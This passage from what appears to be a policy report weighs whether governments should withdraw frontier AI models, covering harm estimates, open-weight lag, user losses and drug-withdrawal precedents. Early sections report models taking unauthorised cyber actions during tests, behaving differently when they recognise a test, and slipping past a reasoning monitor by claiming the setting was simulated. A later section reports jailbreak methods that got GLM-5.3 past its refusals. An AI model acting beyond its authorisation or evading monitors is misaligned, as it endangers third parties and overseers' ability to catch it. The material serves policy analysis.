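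Better containment would have done more to prevent the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It also ran the transcripts through the safeguards of its public products and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, while a separate filter in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic was testing its own filters after the event, but the results are the most direct evidence available that the public version is safer than the one that caused the damage.

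The unauthorised actions still matter to a decision about public models, since a customer's agent may run on the same weights. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But customers increasingly give agents hard tasks, broad access and many hours to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after Anthropic had completed a 24-hour review designed to catch it. Reviewers should therefore look first at products that let a model act unsupervised for long periods, and at vetted customers who have fewer safeguards than the public. A question-and-answer service built on the same model is much less likely to cause such incidents.

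### How models that recognise tests weaken reassuring results

A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere. Current models often detect signs that a situation is artificial. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that this had become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable.

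A calculation with invented figures shows how much it can matter whether a model recognises tests. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe model never misbehaves. If the unsafe model recognises no tests, it passes 20% of the time, so a safe model is five times as likely to pass. A reviewer who initially thought a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is unsafe at 17% after one pass. If the unsafe model instead recognises half of all tests and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 60% of the time, and the reviewer should put the chance at 38%. Repeating the same test helps less than running independent tests would, because a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

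Recognizing a test can also make a model's result look worse than it should, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack expecting no one to be hurt. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In every case, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

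The incident suggests that such statements are a poor excuse. In July, Anthropic described its breaches as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was part of the exercise, but it later withdrew that explanation. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcript from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted more readily that its actions might do harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the situation as one with nothing real at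 stake.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test, which will catch a repetition of the same failure, but a model may next fail in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

Recognising a test cannot give a model an ability it lacks. When Astra breaks into a hardened network, it shows that it can do at least that much, whatever it believed about the network. Evidence that a model can cause harm is therefore more reliable than evidence that it will not, and a reviewer should not dismiss an alarming ability test because a behavioural test was clean. Monitored use on real tasks would give better evidence of good behaviour, because a model would see fewer signs of a test. Developers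 hold nearly all records of such use, so a government would need the power to inspect them.

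## Estimating how much risk a withdrawal would remove

A criminal who loses access to one model may use another, so withdrawing a dangerous model can remove much less risk than the model poses. In a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, attackers used Claude to break into a few organisations. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude beforehand and the attackers had moved to a rival's model that worked just as well, the victims would have been no safer.

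### A formula for the risk removed

A simple formula separates the two quantities a government has to estimate:

risk removed = *H* × (1 − *s*)

*H* is the model's contribution to expected harm over some period, such as a year, with its current safeguards in place. *s* is the share of that harm that would still happen after a withdrawal, through rival models, open-weight models, stolen or copied weights, or the developer's own continued use. The withdrawal would prevent the remaining share, 1 − *s*.

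Nobody can measure either number precisely, but the formula shows which evidence is relevant to each. Capability tests and jailbreak tests help to estimate *H* but not *s*, which depends on what else people could use.

The share that reappears also varies by route to harm, so it is easier to estimate each route separately. The figures below are invented and describe a closed model with a total expected harm of 100 units a year.

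| Route to harm | Before withdrawal | After withdrawal | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse the public service | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Customers' agents act without authorisation | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Thieves run stolen weights | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The developer's own use and tests go wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 17 |

Here *s* is 83%, and the withdrawal removes 17 units. It leaves the last two routes open because the weights stay on the developer's servers and a thief who already has a copy keeps it. Closing the service might make future theft slightly less likely, since fewer machines would hold the weights. The developer's own use matters more than its place in the table suggests, because most of the 2026 incidents with a known cause began on developers' or testers' computers.

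### Closed rivals as substitutes

The nearest substitute for a withdrawn model is usually a rival's closed model, which people can start using the same day. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and Epoch AI cites an observation that they perform about equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a government had acted against Mythos Preview alone, anyone able to get past OpenAI's safeguards would still have had a model of similar ability.

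The people who made this comparison also pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence about *H*. It suggests that a well-protected model may do less harm than its test scores indicate, but a few months without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if the yearly risk were uncomfortably high.

How much a withdrawal would change the risk of agents exceeding their instructions depends on how the replacement model behaves. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Astra and its customers moved their agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, this risk could fall or rise. Sol attacked outside targets less often than Astra in AISI's simulations but exceeded its limits more often in OpenAI's tests, so the outcome depends on which test better resembles the customers' work.

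### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models matter more in the long run, because no government can take back the copies. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. For each day since the start of the year, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up to. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models.

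That estimate covers general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned that its results cannot be used to draw conclusions about other abilities, or to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

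The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, soon came close to matching Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model on flaws in the Chrome browser. As Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its findings broadly match those of the US government's CAISI, which put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

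GLM-5.3 is further behind on other tests, including Epoch's combined cyber index, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The evaluator Irregular found that the model could complete only three of 13 multistage attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The gap also varies between developers. Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, performed significantly below the newest closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

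For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working range for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, so a government worried mainly about biological weapons should have the best open-weight models tested before it decides about closed ones. If the open-weight models are far behind in biology, withdrawing the closed models could remove more risk, and for longer, than one would estimate from the hacking figures.

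### How many months a withdrawal would buy

Withdrawing one closed model while its rivals stay available may hinder a determined attacker for less than a day. Withdrawing every comparable closed model at once would help until open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models take *g* months to match a new closed model, and that model has already been in service for *a* months, the benefit of a joint withdrawal lasts about *g* − *a* months.

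As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5 has been out for six months. If open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months, withdrawing it and every equally capable model would deny attackers its level of hacking ability for at most one more month. GPT-6 Astra has been out for three months, so the benefit would last one to four months. If the lag held, a treaty that took a year to negotiate would take effect after open-weight models had matched every model now in service.

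Cost is unlikely to slow attackers. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models whose performance they matched or trailed.

For an attacker who cannot defeat a closed model's safeguards, an open-weight model becomes the better tool even sooner, because it only has to beat the help that the protected service will provide. On subjects that Fable 5 blocks, that help comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.3 has probably passed Opus 4.8, since it came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

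A compute cap could lengthen these gaps. Epoch estimates that three Chinese open-weight models released between December 2025 and January 2026 took between 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Kimi K2.5) to train. Their developers could keep training models with that much compute and publishing the weights under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cap were 10²⁴, nobody could train a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 until methods became 5.8 times as efficient, which would take about 19 months if efficiency tripled each year. A joint withdrawal would therefore help for longer under a low cap, but only against abilities beyond those of GLM-5.3 and the other models people had already downloaded.

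Withdrawal might also slow the open-weight developers directly. The Decoder suggests that distillation from a stronger model may explain Kimi K3's shortfall in hacking. If these developers train their models on the outputs of closed models, closing the public services would deprive them of new training data. It is unclear how much they rely on distillation, so a reviewer should leave this possible benefit out of the main estimate.

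### Above-cap models with published weights

When the above-cap model is itself open-weight, *s* is close to 1 from the start, because people keep their copies and can pass them on. Several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, according to Kumari.

A government can still order the companies that run open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware to stop serving a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these hosts know which models they serve. Such an order would inconvenience casual users and might stop some opportunistic misuse, but it would barely affect a state-backed group with its own chips.

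### The marginal-risk method

The formula applies an older idea in reverse. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues developed a method for assessing it in early 2024, when governments were debating whether developers should be allowed to publish weights at all. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
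2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk beyond those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. One common fault was showing that a model could supply dangerous information without checking whether a web search could too. They also analyzed two threats themselves and found that open-weight models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier to produce than older software did. Open-weight models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could also use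 AI.

The second finding is now out of date by the method's own standards. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and in 2024 there was no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Marginal risk therefore needs to be reassessed when models improve, even if the model under review has not changed.

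To apply the method to a withdrawal, reviewers would ask what attackers and defenders would use once the model was gone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI takes control from humans, the main concern of those who want a cap.

Developers use the same reasoning about their own models. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, after finding that other open-weight models already scored about as well in biology. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do.

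Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

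This is reasonable for a single company, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none. But each such adjustment also lowers the standard that the next company can compare itself to.

### How total risk can climb while no model looks worth withdrawing

Suppose a regulator withdraws a model only if it raises expected harm by at least 15% above the level already possible with available models. Five companies release models in turn, and each model raises expected harm by 10%. Every model passes, yet expected harm has risen by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The rule never required the regulator to judge whether the total was acceptable.

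The same problem arises when two existing models are equally dangerous. Suppose expected harm would be 20 units with neither model available, 100 with either one alone, and 110 with both. Withdrawing only one model would remove 10 units, whereas withdrawing both would remove 90. Each developer can therefore truthfully argue that closing its own service would achieve little while the other's remains available.

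This is a serious objection to judging each model only against the others on the market. One reply is to use a fixed baseline, such as what people could do on a chosen date before any above-cap model existed. Kapoor and colleagues' method permits this, because it allows comparison with hypothetical baselines as well as the present. Compared with a world that has neither model, each model in the example adds 80 units, so the availability of one no longer reduces the risk attributed to the other.

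Comparing a model against a fixed baseline shows whether it is dangerous, but not how much risk withdrawing it would remove. A government that could withdraw only one of the two models would still remove just 10 units of risk by doing so.

The better reply is to assess all comparable models together and estimate how much risk withdrawing them all would remove. States that had agreed on a cap on training compute would be well placed to do this, because they could require several developers to withdraw models at once, which no company can do alone. They should group models by ability, regardless of the compute used to train them. Otherwise, states using a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP might shut down the closed services and leave a smaller model of similar ability untouched.

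Joint assessment can be unfair to careful developers, who could lose a well-protected model because of the risk created by badly protected ones. States can reduce this unfairness by assessing the models together but deciding separately which to withdraw. However, the models with the weakest safeguards are often open-weight, and states cannot withdraw those.

### When a withdrawal adds risk

The formula gives a negative number if *s* is above 1, which happens when people move from a withdrawn model to a more dangerous one. It also leaves out the harm that a model prevents. A fuller version subtracts that loss:

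net risk removed = *H* × (1 − *s*) − *D*

*D* is the harm that defenders would have prevented with the model and could not prevent without it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A withdrawal would have stopped that work too.

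AISI describes the open-weight gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without the safeguards. A joint withdrawal would take those models away from defenders during that time. If it delayed attackers by two months but also delayed defenders' repairs by two months, the public might gain nothing.

*D* is hard to estimate because a count of vulnerabilities does not show how many of them attackers would have found or used. Repairs can also add risk temporarily, as the Firefox result shows, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Defenders can switch models too, but hospitals and banks probably take longer than criminals to approve a new tool, so a sudden withdrawal is likely to hurt defenders more at first.

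The other danger is that customers would move to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's testers found that GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when they presented it as an authorised security exercise. Compliance rose to 92% when they wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, and a version modified to remove its refusals complied every time. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Most customers who lost Claude would choose another closed service, where the safeguards should differ much less from Claude's, so this risk comes mainly from the minority who would move to open-weight models.

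Attackers who switched to open-weight models would also be harder to catch. Anthropic was able to close the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Zhipu would have had no accounts to close and probably would not have noticed the attack.

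## Counting what users and the economy would lose

Withdrawing a model also takes it away from the people who use it for ordinary work, study and conversation. Most of them would move to another model, so their loss is the difference in value between the two, plus the cost of switching. For one user over a chosen period:

loss = (*V*₁ − *V*₂) + *C*

*V*₁ is the value the user would have got from the withdrawn model. *V*₂ is the value of the best model the user can still get. *C* is the cost of switching, such as rewriting prompts, testing the replacement and retraining staff. Suppose a small firm gets $1,000 of value a month from one model, could get $950 from the next best, and would spend $200 to switch. Withdrawing the first model would cost the firm $800 over a year, although the model would have been worth $12,000 to it in that time.

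The loss could last longer under a compute cap. Normally a better model comes out within months and makes up for it. A cap would stop developers from training a larger replacement, so the loss would shrink only as they learned to get more ability from less compute.

### What revenue and user counts leave out

In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. CTV News quotes the company as saying its models also reach more than two million businesses. According to the US Census Bureau, 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026.

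These figures show how many people a decision could affect, but not how much each would lose. ChatGPT offers several models, and OpenAI can remove one without closing the service. Users can also switch to other companies' services. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have about a billion monthly users by their owners' counts.

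Revenue can overstate or understate the loss. If all of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose its entire revenue, but the customers might lose very little. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so their loss would not appear in anyone's revenue. A better measure is consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Four of the largest providers earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year.

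### What consumers would want for giving up AI

The most useful estimate of consumer surplus comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American AI users. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate the share of users who would refuse each amount, and used those shares to estimate the average payment users would require.

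The average was $124.50 a month, but half of users would have accepted about $11. A minority who value AI highly therefore account for most of the total. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total was $183 billion when the survey was repeated in July 2026. The number of users had grown, though the average value per user had fallen slightly.

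Nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. The total may be too low, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation caps every valuation at that amount. The total leaves out companies' profits and any harm that AI does to users or others.

The bigger problem for a decision about withdrawal is that the survey measured the value of losing every AI tool at once. Someone who loses one model keeps most of the value by switching to another. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Using several tools also did not significantly raise a person's valuation, which may mean that the average user can easily replace one with another. If every American AI user relied on the withdrawn model and the best remaining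 tool gave them 95% of the value they had before, they would lose about $9 billion of the $183 billion a year, before switching costs.

### Withdrawing one model or every model above 10²⁵ FLOP

If a government withdrew only Claude Fable 5.2, its users could switch to an earlier Claude model or to GPT-6.2 Astra. For a person who wants help with a letter, *V*₁ and *V*₂ would be almost equal. The difference would be larger for a company that chose Fable 5.2 because it did a difficult task better than any rival.

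If states withdrew every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, users would lose all the leading models and many of their predecessors, back to GPT-4. The remaining models would include the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, the latter from January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months on average. If that was true of Kimi K2.5, users would go back to roughly the abilities of September 2025. They might lose less, because newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and some of the small, cheap models that closed developers sell might also be under the limit. A government would need their compute figures to find out.

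In the consumer surveys, the average value that American users put on AI rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. If better models caused the whole rise, returning to the models of mid-2025 would cost the average user $26.50 a month. For 115 million users, that comes to roughly $37 billion a year, or about a fifth of the total surplus in March.

This estimate is probably too high for consumers. People also found more uses for AI in those months, and they would keep many of those uses with an older model. The average value then fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though Anthropic released a much stronger model, Fable 5, in June. Most consumers use AI to look things up, get practical advice or write, and the newest models may not do these things much better. Businesses that give agents long and difficult jobs would lose more, but the survey doesn't cover them.

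Switching would also be more disruptive if everyone had to do it at once. Hundreds of millions of people would move to services that had never handled nearly that many. The chips that ran the withdrawn models could run the replacements, but their owners would need time to set them up. Many Western companies and public bodies would have to decide whether they could rely on Chinese models, several of which have weaker safeguards.

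### What software developers gain from newer tools

The best evidence on what AI adds to paid work comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who may have used AI without it being recorded.

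The size of the gain depends on what one counts. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) but only 30% more releases (finished versions ready for use). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A government that counted commits would greatly overestimate the loss from withdrawal.

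The study separates generations of tools, so it also gives an idea of what developers would lose by returning to older ones. With only autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, developers made about 40% more commits and 10% more releases than with no AI. Going back from agents to autocomplete would halve commits, from 2.8 to 1.4 times the level without AI, but cut releases by only about 15%, from 1.3 to 1.1 times. Even withdrawing every model above 10²⁵ FLOP should reduce output less than this, since developers could still run agents on the less capable models that remained.

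*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) per active developer had risen 2.09-fold. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46-fold.

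These developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. But they also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies should expect smaller gains from AI and smaller losses from its withdrawal. Older trials found effects in both directions, and both papers cite one that found experienced developers were 19% slower with AI.

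Neither study measures the loss from withdrawing one particular model. He et al. could not separate the effects of three successive Claude models because each release coincided with a general rise in AI use. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer et al. found that gains followed the timing of major model launches, so newer models probably do help, but nobody can yet say how much a single version helps.

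Most of the gain in the company study came with accumulated use, after an initial jump of about 12%. If that experience applied only to one product, developers who switched would lose much of the gain. The company dropped one of its two main tools, Cursor, in February 2026, and its output kept rising. This is a mildly encouraging sign that experience carries over, although most developers were already using the other tool, Claude Code.

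### How people reacted to losing GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed some version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT three times, and together these removals are the best-documented case of users losing a model.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports. Few of them can have lost much from the withdrawal, because the update was only days old and the previous version was still available.

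The April episode also suggests that what users like is not a reliable measure of benefit. In OpenAI's trials before release, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that its behaviour could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional over-reliance. A survey of those users might have found that they placed a high value on a version that was bad for some of them.

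The removal in August 2025 caused much more distress. On 6 and 7 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users that summer, though no good count exists of how many preferred GPT-4o. Users began protesting within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on X. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Some people had spent a long time learning to get good results from the model and had built their working routines around it. One creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner,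 and many objected to having the choice taken from them.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who protest in public are not typical users, so the posts show what kinds of loss occurred but not how common each was. Reactions also differed by country. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones. A government that judged the likely reaction from English-language posts could badly misjudge the reaction in other countries.

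Some of the anger was about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the wider campaign by theme. Posts about the company's response and whether people could trust it were about as common as posts about experiences with the model, at roughly 15% each. OpenAI might have prevented some of these complaints by handling the removal better.

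User counts barely reflected the protest. ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn, but its weekly users still rose to 800 million by October. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, links the slowdown to the backlash and to stronger competition.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the last time on 13 February 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since added ways to adjust the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% would be at most about 900,000 people a day.

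That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI had just over 50 million of them, so the share among subscribers could have been nearly 2%. Some users tried to recreate the model rather than let it go, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

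### What notice and a successor do to the cost

Developers often replace models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, gave three months' notice in November and retired it after about six months, on the same day as GPT-4o, which had lasted an unusually long 21 months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired less than a month later, on 11 March 2026. These retirements weaken any claim that people cannot do without a particular model, since most of ChatGPT's users have already changed models several times.

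A successor that does the same work as well or better removes the difference between *V*₁ and *V*₂. Advance notice reduces *C*, because people can test the replacement while the old model still works. OpenAI also made switching easier by automatically moving old conversations and users' custom versions of ChatGPT to newer models. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large organisations can turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

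Users and the economy would probably lose more from a government-ordered withdrawal than they did from these retirements. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, after nearly everyone had stopped choosing it, whereas a government is more likely to act against a recent model at the height of its use. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use a model, so this was a restriction rather than a withdrawal. After an ordinary retirement, people move to a newer model, but many would have to go back to an older one if the newest model were withdrawn.

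The older model might no longer be available, because developers retire models quickly. But a developer that has kept the weights can bring a model back quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025. A government that expects to withdraw a model could cheaply reduce the loss by having the developer keep the previous model ready.

If the model is dangerous, a notice period also gives attackers more time to use it. When the danger is urgent, there may be no time for notice, as when Anthropic had 90 minutes to shut down Fable 5 in June. A tested replacement matters even more in such cases.

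### Losses that remain even with notice

Some software will break however long the notice is. A program may depend on a model answering in an exact format or interpreting an instruction in a particular way, and even a replacement that is better overall can get these details wrong. With enough notice, a company can find and fix such faults, but nobody will fix a program whose maker has closed or stopped maintaining it. Some customers also pay a developer to fine-tune a closed model on their own data. They don't hold the weights, so they lose the customised version along with the original and have to pay for the work again.

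Researchers would lose the ability to repeat experiments on a withdrawn model. During a notice period they could save its answers to questions they had already thought of, but afterwards they could not ask new ones. This would affect medical or social research that used the model as an instrument, as well as research on the model's safety. If someone later disputed the reason for the withdrawal, outside testers could not check it. The developer could avoid most of this loss by keeping the weights and letting approved researchers use them.

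Critical services need a separate estimate, because the average loss per user is a poor guide to what they would lose. If a hospital used a model to summarise patients' records, a day without it might only slow staff down, or it might delay urgent treatment. That would depend on whether the hospital had another approved system and whether staff still knew how to do the work themselves. A government should therefore ask hospitals, emergency services and benefit offices what they would do without the model before it sets a withdrawal date.

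The company that He and colleagues studied shows how dependence on AI can build up without anyone planning it. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The share that a person reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review had risen from about 19% to 84%. Each human reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. If the company lost one model, another could take over the writing and reviewing. If it lost every capable model at once, it would have to maintain a much larger body of code, some of which no person had ever reviewed, and hiring and training people to do that might take longer than a three-month notice period.

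## Borrowing the tests used to withdraw medicines, aircraft and other products

Before a government withdraws a model, it has to decide what the evidence must show, who must show it, and how a withdrawn model could return. The EU's AI Act covers these points only in outline. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and household goods have settled them in detail, and their cases show which rules worked and which were too slow.

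### How American law removes a medicine

A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for particular uses. Under section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), the government can withdraw that approval after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. To do so, it must make one of several findings. One is that tests or experience show the drug to be unsafe when people use it as approved. Another is that new evidence, considered together with the old, means the drug "is not shown to be safe". A third is that there is no longer substantial evidence that the drug works.

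The words "not shown to be safe" make withdrawal much easier. Suppose a new trial suggests that a drug causes strokes but is too small to prove it. The FDA could not prove the drug unsafe, but it could argue that nobody has shown it to be safe. Its hearing rules also put the burden of showing safety on the company. To use this ground, though, the government needs new evidence or results from a new test method, so it can't just reinterpret the old data.

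The ordinary withdrawal procedure is slow, and the drug normally stays on sale until the procedure ends. Ineffective drugs can remain on the market especially long. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes how an expert panel judged the decongestant phenylephrine safe and effective in tablet form, although few of the studies it examined had found any benefit. The FDA announced plans to remove phenylephrine from cold medicines in 2024, about 50 years later.

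Section 505(e) also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if they find an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent hazard"

Phenformin, which lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, was the first drug suspended under this power. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for a suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA held a public hearing in May and began ordinary withdrawal proceedings. On 25 July the secretary ordered an end to general sales within 90 days.

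Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the order. Judge Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, refused, and approved the five considerations the secretary had used:

1. How severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings continued.
2. How likely the drug was to cause that harm during that time.
3. What patients would risk by losing the drug, given the other treatments available and the time they needed to adjust.
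4. How likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal.
5. Whether another measure could protect the public.

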